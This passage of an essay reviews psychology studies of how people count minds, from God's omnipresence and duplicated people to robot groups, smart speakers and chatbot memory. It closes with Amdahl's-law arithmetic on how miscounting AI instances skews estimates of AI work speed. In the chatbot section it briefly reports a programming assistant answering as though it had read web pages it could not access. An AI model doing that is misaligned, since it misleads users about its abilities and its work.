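
### Long practice

The intuition seems to persist even after many years with the doctrine. In 2018 the same research group tested Christians aged 18 to 87, most of them Roman Catholics. According to the Psychonomic Society's *God is human-like*, a summary of that study, they were 7 per cent less accurate and slower on inconsistent statements, and neither difference shrank with age. Three participants had master's degrees in theology and had taught religion. All three were slower on the inconsistent statements, and two were less accurate.

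The study compared older people with younger ones and did not follow anyone over time, so a difference between generations could hide some learning. Religious life also gives people plenty of practice addressing God as a person. An engineer who spends years reading logs from separate instances gets a different kind of practice and might learn more. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that familiarity alone will correct the mistake.

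Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2015) review this literature in *How Children and Adults Represent God's Mind* and offer three explanations, which they regard as compatible, for why adults keep a human-like idea of God. People may have learned it from adults in childhood, or it may be a by-product of how human minds evolved. The third explanation is "anchoring and adjustment", in which people estimate something unfamiliar by starting from a value that comes easily to mind and adjusting it, usually by too little. Someone thinking about God would start from a human mind, quite possibly their own, and correct for the differences. In a study the review describes, believers' own opinions on social issues matched the opinions they attributed to God more closely than those they attributed to other people.

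Anchoring would explain the slow answers, since adjustment takes time. Barlev and colleagues instead propose a conflict between two stored ideas, which would also explain them. True-or-false answers can't easily distinguish these accounts. Both suggest that people in a hurry, such as those who have to review many AI runs in an afternoon, will make more of these mistakes.

The review also describes a brain-scanning study that avoids the wording problem in another way. Danish Christians prayed in their own words, recited the Lord's Prayer, recited a nursery rhyme, and told Santa Claus their wishes. Praying in their own words produced the most activity in regions associated with reasoning about human minds. This suggests they were addressing God as a person, but it doesn't show how many places they thought God was in.

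### Outside mainstream Christianity

So far, only Christians have been given the quartets. Barlev and colleagues say that Jews might respond differently, because in an American survey only 25 per cent of Jews said that God is a person one can have a relationship with, compared with 72 per cent of Protestants. They doubt the result would change much, but have not tested this.

Shtulman and Lindeman (2016), in *Attributes of God*, asked mostly Christian and mostly Hindu groups whether various human properties could apply to God. Both groups attributed more psychological properties to God than bodily ones, and did so faster, more consistently and more confidently. The pattern reversed when they denied God a property, with more hesitation over psychological properties than bodily ones. Shtulman and Lindeman conclude that people give God a mind by default, and a body only after further thought.

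That seems to conflict with the experiments by Barlev and colleagues, in which God's physical presence caused at least as much delay as God's mind, but the questions were different. Shtulman and Lindeman's bodily properties included breathing, eating and having a heart. People can easily deny that God has a heart and still picture God in a particular place. If that is right, they could also know that an AI system has no body and still assume that it is in one place.

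Tradition does affect what people say when asked directly. Shaman, Saide and Richert (2018), in *Dimensional Structure of and Variation in Anthropomorphic Concepts of God*, questioned 341 people about human-like properties of God's mind, body and biology. More religious participants attributed fewer human-like psychological properties to God. In an earlier study they describe, Muslim parents were more certain than Protestant, Catholic or non-religious parents that God could not do things such as forget or get wet in the rain. That fits Chilcott's suggestion about the teaching of Krishna's devotees, but without a timed task we can't tell whether a tradition changes quick inferences or only stated beliefs.

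### One man on two planets

People have a doctrine to follow about God, but they have less obvious reason to accept that an ordinary human being was in two places at once. Many philosophers have assumed that nobody would accept it. Derek Parfit, for instance, thought it would be "intolerable" to deny that two bodies living at opposite ends of the earth were different people.

Weaver and Turri (2018), in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, tested this assumption on about 650 people. In their first story, a man called Derek steps into a machine on Earth and asks to visit his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars. The machine scans his body and sends the information to both planets. On each, a figure steps out and gets a hug. Derek's house on Earth is now empty. Seventy per cent of readers chose "Derek hugged his wife and Derek hugged his mother" as the best description. In a control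 version, a figure stepped out only on Venus, and Derek's mother hugged a delivery person. There, 86 per cent said that Derek had hugged his wife and someone else had hugged his mother.

Five more experiments varied the story. The table leaves out the control groups.

| What happens to Derek | Readers | Said Derek did both things | Placed Derek in both places | Do the two figures become one again? |
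|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits his wife and his mother | 50 | 70% | 56% | No |
| Each half of his brain goes into a new body | 51 | 73% | 51% | No |
| Fetches clothes, or his two children, from two planets | 101 | 78% | 81% | Yes |
| The same errand for clothes, after a rest of a second, an hour or a week | 154 | 80% | 77% | Yes |
| The same errand, with weight gained or lost on the way | 100 | 77% | 88% | Yes |
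| A shorter version with exact clock times | 48 | 70% | 79% | Yes |

It made no detectable difference whether the two figures stayed apart for a second or a week, or whether one got heavier while the other got lighter. Weaver and Turri conclude that the ordinary idea of a person does not limit someone to one place at a time.

The last column shows a reason for caution. In the bottom four stories, the two figures go back into the machine and one man steps out on Earth with both the shirt and the trousers. A reader who knows this ending has good reason to describe the whole story as one man's errand. The question about place also changed. The first two experiments asked where Derek was at the end of the story, while the others asked whether he had been in each place "at any point in the story". Someone could say yes to both Venus and Mars without thinking that he was on both at once.

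When the figures stayed apart, only about half of the readers placed Derek in both places. In the first experiment, 35 readers said that Derek had hugged both women but only 28 put him on both planets, so at least seven accepted the first claim but not the second, which seems to follow from it. Half is still far more than philosophers had expected. AI instances usually stay apart too, so the lower rates are probably the better guide to how people think about them.

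Weaver and Turri leave open whether people would accept one person being in five, ten or a hundred places. They also did not test what happens when the copies develop different beliefs or memories. A widely used AI model has far more than a hundred instances, and their contexts differ from one another starting with the first message.

### What "both" might mean

Identity is transitive, so if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. If the man on Venus is Derek, and Derek is the man on Mars, then the man on Venus is the man on Mars. Someone who says that both men are Derek but thinks of them as two people contradicts this rule. De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, suspected that people who answer "both" don't really think of one person as two.

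They first changed the story so that the original survived. Participants imagined that scientists had made a perfect copy of them, then said who was "you". When the original was alive and the story did not describe the copy's point of view, 87 per cent chose the original and 13 per cent said "both". A description of waking up as the copy raised the share who chose the copy from 6 to 33 per cent.

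In another experiment, the original died and was then revived. The share who identified with the copy fell from 32 to 16 per cent after the revival, as we would expect if people think they can be only one of the two. But of the people who had first chosen the copy, 41 per cent switched to "both" and only 23 per cent switched to the original, which suggests that some people accept being both.

When the original disappears and two identical figures remain, a majority again says that both are the original. In a version of the Derek story, 62 per cent said that both figures were Derek. De Freitas and Rips asked a second group which of the two could get into bed with Derek's wife, a question with more at stake, and 57 per cent said both. They treat the drop as a sign that the commitment to "both" is shallow, and their statistical model did find a difference. But the drop looks like weak evidence,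 because with groups of 138 and 131 people a simple comparison of the two percentages would not rule out chance, and most people still answered "both" when more was at stake.

In their last and more informative experiment, about a hundred people imagined being at two houses at the same time, then chose the picture that best matched what they had managed to imagine. Only 26 per cent chose two consciousnesses. The rest chose a single consciousness that saw the houses side by side like a split screen (30 per cent), flipped between them (24 per cent), or saw one scene laid over the other (19 per cent). Yet the whole group's average agreement that they existed at both houses at once was 78 on a scale from 0 to 100.

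De Freitas and Rips compare this to the fourth dimension, which people can accept without being able to picture. The result may reflect a limit of imagination more than a belief about identity, since it is hard to imagine having two points of view at once, whatever one thinks about copies. But it shows that people can say "I am in both places" while picturing one mind with two views.

The phrase "same person" is ambiguous because it can refer to someone's character as well as to how many people there are. *One—But Not the Same*, a philosophical paper that discusses studies of this kind, points out that we can tell one man's life story, calling him "he" from boyhood to old age, and still leave open whether he was the "same person" throughout. Asking whether two instances are "the same AI" would be similarly ambiguous.

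### A copied body and a copied mind

Studies of copied animals come closer to the question of what each copy knows. Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012), in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, showed five- and six-year-olds a machine with two boxes, lights and switches that seemed to duplicate whatever was put inside. A child first met a live hamster and learned that it had a blue heart, a broken tooth and a marble in its stomach. The child then gave it some experiences by tickling it, showing it a drawing and letting it hear the child's name. The hamster went into one box, and a moment later there was a hamster in each. (The second was a sibling of the first.)

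Hood reports in a HuffPost article that about a third of the children said the second hamster had none of the first one's properties. The others thought some had been copied, more often the marble, tooth and heart than the memories. When the machine duplicated a digital camera, children were more willing to believe that the copy contained a record of what the first one had captured. Giving the first hamster a name made them less willing to believe its memories had been copied.

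Adults also credit a copy with more of the original's physical properties than its mental ones. Forstmann and Burgmer (2015), in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, told 98 people about a device that copies a hamster molecule for molecule, and stressed that the copy is 100 per cent identical. People rated from 1 to 7 how far the copy had each of the original's properties. Physical properties averaged 5.77 and mental ones 3.91. The gap was smaller when the hamsters had no names, 5.63 against 4.45.

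Forstmann and Burgmer then replaced the hamster with either a human scientist or a robot. The copied scientist scored 6.26 for physical properties and 4.92 for mental ones. The copied robot scored 5.93 for physical properties and 5.94 for what it could compute or had stored, so the gap disappeared. In a separate survey, 95 per cent of people said the scientist had a mind, but only 23 per cent said the robot did.

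This makes it hard to guess how people would treat an AI model, since the answer may depend on whether they think of it as having a mind or as a machine. A perfect copy of a hamster should have the hamster's memories, so the people who doubted this were wrong, but a fresh instance of a model doesn't remember another instance's conversation. Someone who thought of the fresh instance like the second hamster would correctly expect this, although for the wrong reason. Someone who thought of it like the robot might wrongly expect it to have everything the first instance had.

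People may also reason differently about different contents of a mind. In *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, participants who thought that a conscious perception was located in the brain also tended to expect mental traits other than knowledge to appear in a replica of the body. Their answers about knowledge did not follow this pattern. With AI instances, users usually most need to be right about what each one knows.

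Researchers disagree about whether people naturally treat minds as separate from bodies. Forstmann and Burgmer take their results to show that people do. Barlev and colleagues argue against this, because a God without a body would then be easy to think about, and it isn't. Berent, in *How to tell a dualist?*, suggests that our sense of what a self is may be mixed and even contradictory. If so, each experiment may be bringing out a different part of it.

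### Quick inferences and considered verdicts

Many of the Christians who judged the statements about churches accepted, when asked directly, that one being could be in several places, and so did many of the readers who were asked about Derek and the two planets. The expectation that a person is in one place appeared in timed tests, where people answered more slowly and made more mistakes. Weaver and Turri's readers had the story in front of them and no reason to hurry, and the experiments did not measure how long they took. They may have had the same expectation and overruled it.

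Forstmann and Burgmer's work suggests that haste may change answers about copies. They asked 73 people to hold a string of characters in memory while judging the duplicated hamster. The gap between the copy's physical and mental properties was 0.90 points for people with an easy string ("1234567") and 1.77 for people with a hard one ("n63#m1Q"). One could test whether the same applies to place by giving readers of the Derek story their own quartet of statements, such as "Derek is on Venus when he is not on Mars", and timing the answers.

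The two cases also differ in the number of minds. In Christian doctrine, God at one church and God at another are one mind, which knows everything at both. The two Dereks begin with the same memories, but after that each sees only his own planet. A reader who says that both are Derek may be thinking of one mind in two places, or of two people with an equal claim to the name. De Freitas and Rips describe another group's experiment, in which people imagined splitting into two copies and had to divide $100,000 between them. Most divided it evenly, but one would do the same for two heirs, so the result doesn't show whether they imagined one mind or two.

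Researchers could separate these readings by asking participants whether the man on Venus knows what Derek's mother has just said on Mars. Someone who pictures one mind in two places should say yes, while someone who pictures two people should say no. Neither Weaver and Turri nor De Freitas and Rips asked this, so we can't tell from their results whether people who accept many copies of one agent also expect the copies to share what they learn. The manager who told one instance about the bankrupt supplier made this mistake. The people who imagined a split screen seem the most likely to make it, because a single viewer of two screens sees what is on both.

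## How users count minds in robot groups, voice assistants and chatbots

Asking about robots is an easier way to find out what people expect copies to share than asking about duplicated people, because one program really can run several robot bodies at once. Researchers in human-robot interaction usually distinguish four ways minds and bodies can be matched. In a *one-for-one* group, each body has its own mind, as with people. In a *one-for-all* group, one mind runs all the bodies at once. In *re-embodiment*, a mind leaves one body and moves into another, and in *co-embodiment*, several minds share a single body.

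Someone who pictures an AI model as one very fast worker visiting each user in turn is imagining re-embodiment, in which a mind moves between bodies but is in only one at a time. Someone who thinks the model attends to everybody at once is imagining one-for-all. A model's instances don't exactly fit any of the four arrangements, because they have the same weights but separate contexts. *Identity Performance in Multi-Robot Distributed Systems*, by Williams, Ayers and colleagues, describes a closer match, in which many devices each have a copy of one identity. The paper's example is Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa.

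### Three robots at a help desk

In *You Had Me at Hello* (2022), Bejarano, Reig and colleagues showed 166 adults short animations in which three robots introduced themselves at a help desk. Each person saw seven of the 42 versions. In one version, the robots spoke in turn and called themselves Bailey, Jordan and Peyton. In another, all three said in unison that they were Riley. After each animation, participants wrote how many robots there were and how many "individuals", meaning "a single coherent thing with whom you can interact". They also described how the individuals were related to one another and to the robots' bodies, and how they themselves would get attention at the desk.

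The researchers then labelled 586 of the 1,112 responses one-for-all and 542 one-for-one, while 122 got neither label. The counts add up to more than 1,112 because about 138 responses got both labels. This often happened when one robot spoke for the other two, and some people thought the speaker had its own mind while the silent pair shared one.

All three robots had the same name and voice in 28 of the 42 animations, and each had its own in only six. A different mix would have given different totals, so the totals don't show that people in general are evenly split. The more useful result is how the answers changed from one animation to another.

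People tended to see one mind when the robots spoke together, said "we", and shared a name and a voice, and three minds when each robot said "I" and had its own name and voice. Bejarano and colleagues measured the evidence for these links with Bayes factors, which show how many times more likely the data are if a cue matters than if it doesn't. Researchers usually call a factor above 100 extreme evidence. The factors here ranged from about 10³² for how a robot referred to the others to about 10¹⁰¹ for naming.

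Names and voices also affected how people described the relationship between the robots. The table shows four of the eleven labels, each as a percentage of all labels given for that kind of animation. The most common label not shown was "collaborators", at 24 per cent when each robot had its own name and voice.

| Names and voices | One and the same entity | Members of a group | Separate individuals | One in charge of the others |
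|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot had its own | 2% | 22% | 46% | 1% |
| All three shared one | 27% | 24% | 8% | 7% |
| Only one robot spoke and had a name | 6% | 18% | 10% | 21% |

The bottom row most resembles an AI tool in which a lead instance reports to the user on other instances' work. A user who sees only the lead's messages may well picture a boss with a staff. That picture would fit the division of labour, but it could lead the user to wrongly expect the staff to have different blind spots from the boss.

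### How far to trust the help-desk results

We can't tell from the very large Bayes factors which cue affected people's answers, because the cues varied together. For example, the eight animations in which only one robot spoke were also the eight in which only one had a name. The analysis also seems to have treated each person's seven responses as if they came from seven different people, which can make evidence look stronger than it is.

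The labelling is a more serious concern. To check it, two coders labelled some of the same responses, and Bejarano and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders agreed on one-for-all 84.7 per cent of the time, with a moderate kappa of 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). They agreed on one-for-one 93.3 per cent of the time, but with a kappa of only 0.14.

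Two coders can have high agreement but a low kappa when a label applies to almost none or almost all of the responses, because they would then mostly agree by chance. The one-for-one figures imply a chance agreement of about 92 per cent. If both coders used the label about equally often, they applied it to roughly 4 or 96 per cent of the responses they both read, whereas it applied to nearly half of the full set. The responses used for the check were therefore unusual, so we can learn little from them about how well the coders could identify one-for-one in the rest.

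The main result doesn't depend entirely on the coders. People also rated how much the robots seemed like a single unit, on scales that Bejarano and colleagues converted to run from 0 to 100. The average was 54 when each robot had its own name and voice and 80 when the robots shared a name and voice. The effect of saying "we" depended on what else the robots said. Robots that only said "we are" scored 87, the highest of any wording, but those that said "we are the Help Desk" and then introduced themselves individually with "I am" scored 58, the lowest.

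This is hard to reconcile with a fixed habit of treating any intelligent system as one agent, because the three bodies looked much the same throughout and a different greeting was enough to change the count. A defender of the one-agent assumption could reply that people had time to think and were asked directly for a number, much like the students who filled in questionnaires about God. Some of the greetings also came close to giving them the answer. A person who counts one mind behind three robots may still expect that mind to serve one customer at a time. The question about getting attention at the desk might have shown whether people expected this, but the researchers used the answers only as part of the overall labelling.

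### Trusting a body and trusting a name

How many minds users count matters to robot designers partly because it affects what people trust. Williams, Ayers and colleagues (2021) proposed Deconstructed Trustee Theory, which predicts that people can trust a robot's body and its identity (roughly, the character with a name and voice) to different degrees. We don't have to make this distinction when a human colleague lets us down. The theory also predicts that seeing either the robot's body or its identity do something blameworthy can increase the difference in trust.

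An online study tested the theory with 210 people, who watched a video of two free-flying robots on a space station. A yellow robot called Honey stayed near the viewer, and a purple one called Bumble flew off. Later, the yellow robot reported an air leak, which Bumble had found in some versions and caused in others. The report came either in Honey's voice, passing on the news about Bumble, or in Bumble's own voice, as if Bumble had borrowed the yellow body. People then rated the reliability and capability of each body and each identity separately.

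When Bumble caused the leak, people lost more trust in Bumble than in the purple body. They also rated the yellow body as less reliable than Honey, the identity that normally used it. Hearing Bumble speak through the yellow body made people less likely to see that body as something it makes sense to trust. Some of the evidence was weak, and not every prediction was confirmed.

The names may also have affected the answers, since "Honey" sounds warm and "Bumble" sounds clumsy. Bejarano and Williams repeated the experiment with 189 people in *A Gender-Controlled Replication Study on Deconstructed Trustee Theory*, calling the robots either Andrew and Tyler or Sarah and Lauren. The first result held up, this time in ratings of both reliability and capability, but the other two did not. A new finding was that people lost trust in the yellow body when it reported the damage, even though it had only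 delivered the news.

In another experiment, with 94 people, Bejarano and Williams (2023) studied how the way a robot group presents itself affects how people distribute trust among its members. They have since cited this work as evidence that presentation can change whether and how people trust a group of robots.

If a failure mainly damages people's trust in the identity, the effect could be large for AI, because all instances of a model usually share a name. A user who stops trusting "Claude" after one bad conversation has stopped trusting all of its instances. That is reasonable if the fault lies in the weights, but less so if it came from a misleading document that only one instance had read. The robot studies can't show how users would divide their trust among instances that share a name, because each robot had its own.

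### Two voices in one robot

A single system can also look like several agents. In *Meet My Sidekick!* (Moore, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked alongside a wheeled robot with a camera for a head and an arm with a gripper. Most were young, and all were very familiar with computers. Each of the study's three versions had 12 people. In one, the robot had a single identity, called Ping. In another, Ping and a second identity, Pong, shared control of the whole robot, and both spoke from its head. In the third, Ping seemed to control the head and base, while Pong seemed to control the arm and spoke through a small speaker on its wrist. Pong had the same voice as Ping, but slightly higher. All the dialogue was scripted, and the same robot did the work in every version.

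Participants marked where they thought each identity was. When control was divided between Ping and Pong, 9 of 12 put Ping in the head and Pong in the gripper. Seven of 12 did the same when the two supposedly shared the whole robot, perhaps because Pong was the one who talked about picking things up.

The robot made deliberate mistakes while it and the participants sorted blocks. Eight of the 12 people who saw the version with divided control blamed Pong alone, while eight of the 12 who saw shared control blamed both Ping and Pong. In a second task, where the robot swept blocks off the table by moving its arm and base together, the difference was less clear and could have been due to chance. Four people also seem to have mixed up the names Ping and Pong.

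The experiment is small, but it suggests that a second name, a change of pitch and a ten-dollar speaker can lead people to see a second agent. Software could have a similar effect without any robot. If a "writer" and a "reviewer" run on the same model, a user may make the independence assumption and treat the reviewer's approval as a separate opinion.

### Two smart speakers with the same name

Dietz, Outa and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of AI Mind*, came closest to testing what people expect one AI device to know about a conversation with another. Their experiment used videos of a man called Scotty. In his home office, Scotty tells a smart speaker called Paisia that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus". He then goes into the dining room and tells a second speaker, also called Paisia, that his favourite song is actually "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". Finally, he returns to the office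 and asks the first speaker to play his favourite song. In a parallel version, both Paisias are women with smartphones. (The researchers also swapped the songs for some viewers.)

With the women, most of the 57 adults expected the first Paisia to play the first song. With the speakers, most expected the second song, which suggests they thought that what Scotty told one speaker would reach the other. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share expecting the first song had a lower limit of 64 per cent for the women and an upper limit of 35 per cent for the speakers.

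A shared name can't explain the difference, because the two women also had the same name. A shared voice might have contributed, since the two smart speakers sounded identical and the women didn't. Owning several smart speakers had no detectable effect, but only 13 of the adults owned several.

The researchers gave the same test to 131 children aged three to eight. By age five, the children expected each speaker to remember only what it had heard, just as they did with the women. The oldest children with several speakers at home may have started to answer more like adults, but the evidence was inconclusive. Dietz and colleagues conclude that children first understand these devices by drawing on what they know about people.

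The adults' answer is right for two connected speakers in one house, but the children's answer is right for two chatbot conversations without a memory feature. An adult who applied the speaker rule to chatbots would make the same mistake as the manager who expected a fresh instance to know about the bankrupt supplier.

The children's answers also complicate the idea that a person template leads to the one-agent assumption. The children seem to have treated the speakers like people, and so counted two agents with separate memories. We can use the template to form expectations about an agent once we have picked it out, but not to decide whether two devices are the same agent. To make the one-agent assumption, someone must first decide that the assistant in every device is one individual, and then expect it to have a person's limits.

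Children have different theories about how voice assistants work. In interviews from the University of Edinburgh's *'Alexa doesn't have that many feelings'* (2023), one child explained that a really smart guy had plugged himself into Alexa, and then into several more, so that "now there's an army". Another thought somebody had recorded every possible sentence and put the recordings in the devices. A third believed that a person on the other end was listening and choosing the songs. The first child's theory is close to how copies of a model work, except that no person is involved.

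Surveys more often ask whether an assistant has a mind than how many there are. The answers below therefore don't show whether people believe in one ChatGPT, for example, or in millions. In *Children may overestimate smart speakers' abilities*, about three in ten children thought a smart speaker could think for itself, and another four in ten were unsure. Live Science's *Many kids are unsure if Alexa and Siri have feelings* adds that only 1 per cent called the devices human, while about 80 per cent called them AI and 15 per cent called them objects. In Stone's *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025), which surveyed 529 people, ChatGPT scored higher for thinking than infants, animals and robots did, but not higher than adults.

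### What chatbot users expect to carry over

Real conversations provide some evidence of how often users assume that a chatbot remembers earlier ones. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) studied 11,429 conversations about Python programming from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that had no user accounts, internet access or memory of earlier conversations. A language model picked out likely cases of misconceptions, and people checked them by hand. They found 450 conversations in which the user made at least one request that relied on an ability the chatbot lacked. The most common assumption, in 221 conversations, was that it could read web pages. Users assumed that it remembered an earlier conversation in only eight. In one of these, the user asked for a reminder of a message they had "passed on to you earlier".

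Eight is a low number, but it doesn't measure how many users held the belief. Most people asking for help with a program have no reason to mention a previous conversation, and the language model may have missed some who did. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a user might just be testing what the chatbot can do. Many chatbots have gained memory features since then, so users now have more reason to expect one conversation to carry over to the next.

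The chatbot often did little to correct users' mistakes. It explicitly said it could not do this kind of thing in only about a quarter of the conversations where users expected it to read the web. In some of the others, it answered as if it had read the page.

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 users in China, mostly in their twenties, about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. Some thought the memory lasted only as long as one chat window. Others thought their chats went into the model's training data, and one of them found that worrying. A third group came closer to the truth, saying that the system picks out or summarises what a user has said and stores it separately. Several said they had no idea.

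The second belief is the most relevant here because it implies that what one person tells the chatbot could become available to everyone. It has some basis, since companies do use some conversations to train later models, but training doesn't connect instances while they are running. The interviews focused on privacy, so we can't tell from them whether people who held this belief thought of the chatbot as one individual.

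Users of AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner, sometimes work hard to keep one individual in existence. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenage users, found that they wrote biographies for their companions, corrected details that the companions had forgotten, and saved prompts. When continuity failed, they copied the old conversation history into a new session. They had evidently noticed that information from one session did not automatically carry over to the next.

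In *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) examined Reddit posts about losing an AI companion, for example because a company had changed the model or closed the service. The posts came from five forums about relationships with AI. Many users distinguished their companion from the technology that ran it. On that view, another user's companion is presumably somebody else, even if the same model produces both. People who post about such losses are probably more attached than most users, so someone who uses a chatbot for help with spreadsheets may not think of it this way.

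### One name and one thread

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, points out that chatbot windows look like the messaging apps people use with friends and family, with one named contact and one continuous conversation. It compares the servers that take turns on a conversation to an agency of identical writers, any of whom can read the script so far and add the next reply.

Within one conversation, thinking of the instances that write a chatbot's replies as one partner does little harm. Each instance has the full transcript, so the user's expectations about what the partner knows are usually correct. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) makes a similar philosophical argument, that a character in a conversation can have a kind of psychological continuity even if different instances produce its replies.

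Confusion starts when a user opens a second conversation, because the chatbot has the same name and manner of speaking and still calls itself "I". Apart from the empty page, there is little on the screen to show what the new instance lacks. A shared name and voice were among the cues that led people at the imaginary help desk to see one mind, even though they could see three bodies. A chatbot user sees only their own conversation, with no sign of the thousands of others.

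Assistants are built for one-to-one conversation in their input format and training, as well as in the chat window. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants, explains that the standard format for feeding a conversation to a model has a single role for the "user". Training then rewards the model for replying well to that user. Given this design, it is unsurprising that users see themselves and the assistant as a pair.

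Designers can choose whether a system presents itself as one agent or several. Williams and colleagues describe a space station where a distant robot discovers a leak and an astronaut needs to be told. The robot beside the astronaut could simply report the leak, say that the distant robot found it, or speak as the distant robot. They suggest that the first wording encourages trust in the system as a whole, while the others encourage people to trust its parts separately. Designers of AI tools face the same choice between "I checked the contract" and "another instance checked the contract, but it had not seen your notes". The second wording is clumsier, but it tells users that the check was made without their notes, which they may need to know.

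An interface could also show users all the instances at once. Bejarano (2025), in *Understanding users' mental models of flexibly configurable multi-robot systems*, built a prototype for managing several robot identities and bodies. A similar display for AI could list the running instances and what each has read. Users might ignore a long list, so the display is worth testing to see whether it helps them predict what each instance knows.

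### The same one, or busy elsewhere

In the film *Her*, a man falls in love with an AI system called Samantha and is shocked to learn that she is talking to 8,316 other people at the same time and is in love with hundreds of others. The scene works because he had assumed he had her to himself. It is unknown whether users of real chatbots make a similar assumption. The philosophical paper *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) notes that Samantha can apparently keep track of all her conversations, whereas the instances of a present-day chatbot have no access to one another's conversations.

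No published study seems to have asked chatbot users directly whether the assistant in a colleague's window is the same one as theirs, whether it knows what they have told their own, or whether an assistant is less attentive when many other people are using it. The closest is the experiment with smart speakers, which covered two devices and one user in one house. Users may have no settled view. Loi observes that someone can feel able to recognise Claude without having distinguished the model from a running copy or a conversation. If so, a direct question might prompt people to invent a count on the spot, and their predictions about particular cases would be better evidence.

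Some companion apps encourage users to imagine that the companion has a life between conversations. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), an app called Miru gives the user's absence an emotional meaning, so that a quiet afternoon becomes part of the companion's history. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat uses a timer to run the model after a period of silence so that it can decide whether to send a message. The model does nothing before the timer goes off, but a user who gets such a message might reasonably wonder what the companion had been doing.

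Users are sometimes right to think that a chatbot is busy, because they share a limited number of processors and replies can slow down when demand is high. Someone who expects a longer wait at those times is correctly thinking of the chatbot as a service. But some users may expect it to lose track of their question because a stranger has asked another one, as a person with too much to do might. A survey question about only whether the chatbot "gets busy" would not distinguish between these beliefs.

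## How a wrong count distorts estimates of what AI could do

A user who wrongly believes that a chatbot is busy with somebody else suffers little harm from the mistake. A wrong count matters more when someone is estimating how soon AI could finish a large project, or how much damage it could do before anyone stopped it. The one-agent assumption and the independence assumption distort such estimates in different ways, and fairly simple arithmetic shows by how much.

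### How much faster a thousand instances are

Suppose a job would take one instance 100 hours. Ninety of those hours are work that any number of instances could share, such as checking separate files. The other ten are steps that must happen in order, such as settling on a plan and later fitting the pieces together. A thousand instances would finish the shared part in about five minutes but still need ten hours for the rest.

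Someone who imagines one worker would expect the job to take 100 hours, about ten times too long, while someone who divides those hours by the number of instances would expect six minutes, about a hundred times too short.

Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the general rule. If *f* is the share of the job that can be split and *N* is the number of instances, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*N*)

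| Share that can be split (*f*) | 10 instances | 100 instances | 1,000 instances | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.999 | 9.9 times | 91 times | 500 times | 1,000 times |

Let *f* stand for the share of a job that instances can do in parallel. Going from 100 instances to 1,000 makes the job only 8 per cent faster when *f* is 0.9, but more than five times as fast when *f* is 0.999. An estimate therefore needs *f* as much as a count of instances, and *f* is usually much harder to find out.

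*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on teams of one to five instances of the same model. Each team had twenty programming subtasks, assigned to specific instances in advance. Teams gained the most on the most divisible jobs, where *f* was 0.9, and almost nothing when *f* was 0.2. The formula ignores time lost to coordination, so it gives an upper limit on the speedup, and the teams mostly stayed under it. On the most divisible jobs, the typical speedup was 2.19 times, while the formula allows 1.8 times for two instances and 3.6 times for five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall detectably below the limit.

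*FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes a system that turns published mathematics into Lean proofs, reports a similar result for a longer job. Proving one theorem took 51.4 hours when instances worked one at a time and 12.3 hours when up to ten worked at once. The parallel run was 4.2 times faster but used 45.7 per cent more tokens. Amdahl's formula gives an *f* of about 0.85 for these times, at which even a thousand instances would be only 6.4 times faster than one. This extrapolation is rough because the 0.85 also reflects any time the instances lost to coordination.

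The structure of a proof helps explain why adding instances can speed up the work only so much. For a larger theorem, *FormaTheoria* found that nearly 30 per cent of the definitions and results depended on nothing else in the project, and half were no more than two steps deep. The final theorem, however, came at the end of a chain of 458 steps. Instances can easily divide the shallow pieces among themselves, but a long chain takes time however many instances there are.

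Preparation can shorten the wait, because an instance can assume step 199 and prove step 200 before step 199 is proved, if someone has already settled exactly what step 199 states. The 59 milestones that Anthropic's staff gave the Fermat team may have helped for this reason. The value of *f* therefore depends partly on how people set up the work, so an estimate based on last year's way of organising agents can be out of date even if the models have not changed.

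### Two very large proofs

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, which took 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code.

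A single worker would have had to write 21 lines of checked mathematics a second, day and night, for more than three weeks. Someone who assumed one instance working at a realistic speed would have concluded that the project was years away.

The two Fermat proofs show the opposite danger of expecting too much from extra instances. The earlier team of dozens took 264 hours (11 days), and the later team of 1,000 took 28.7 hours. If "dozens" meant about 50, the later team had twenty times as many instances but finished only about nine times faster. The extra instances probably account for only part of that speedup, because the later team also had a newer model and a head start from the earlier proof. However, Anthropic's account includes the earlier project's failed attempts, which contributed about 7 per cent of the substantive lines in the finished proof.

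Multiplying one instance's output by the number of instances is sometimes right. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to people working with AI agents, and treats the human thinking that a new kind of problem requires as the part that can't be split. It contrasts this with the computer scientist John Gustafson's point that extra workers can take on more problems in the same time instead of finishing one problem sooner. A thousand instances answering a thousand unrelated customers do a thousand times as much work as one.

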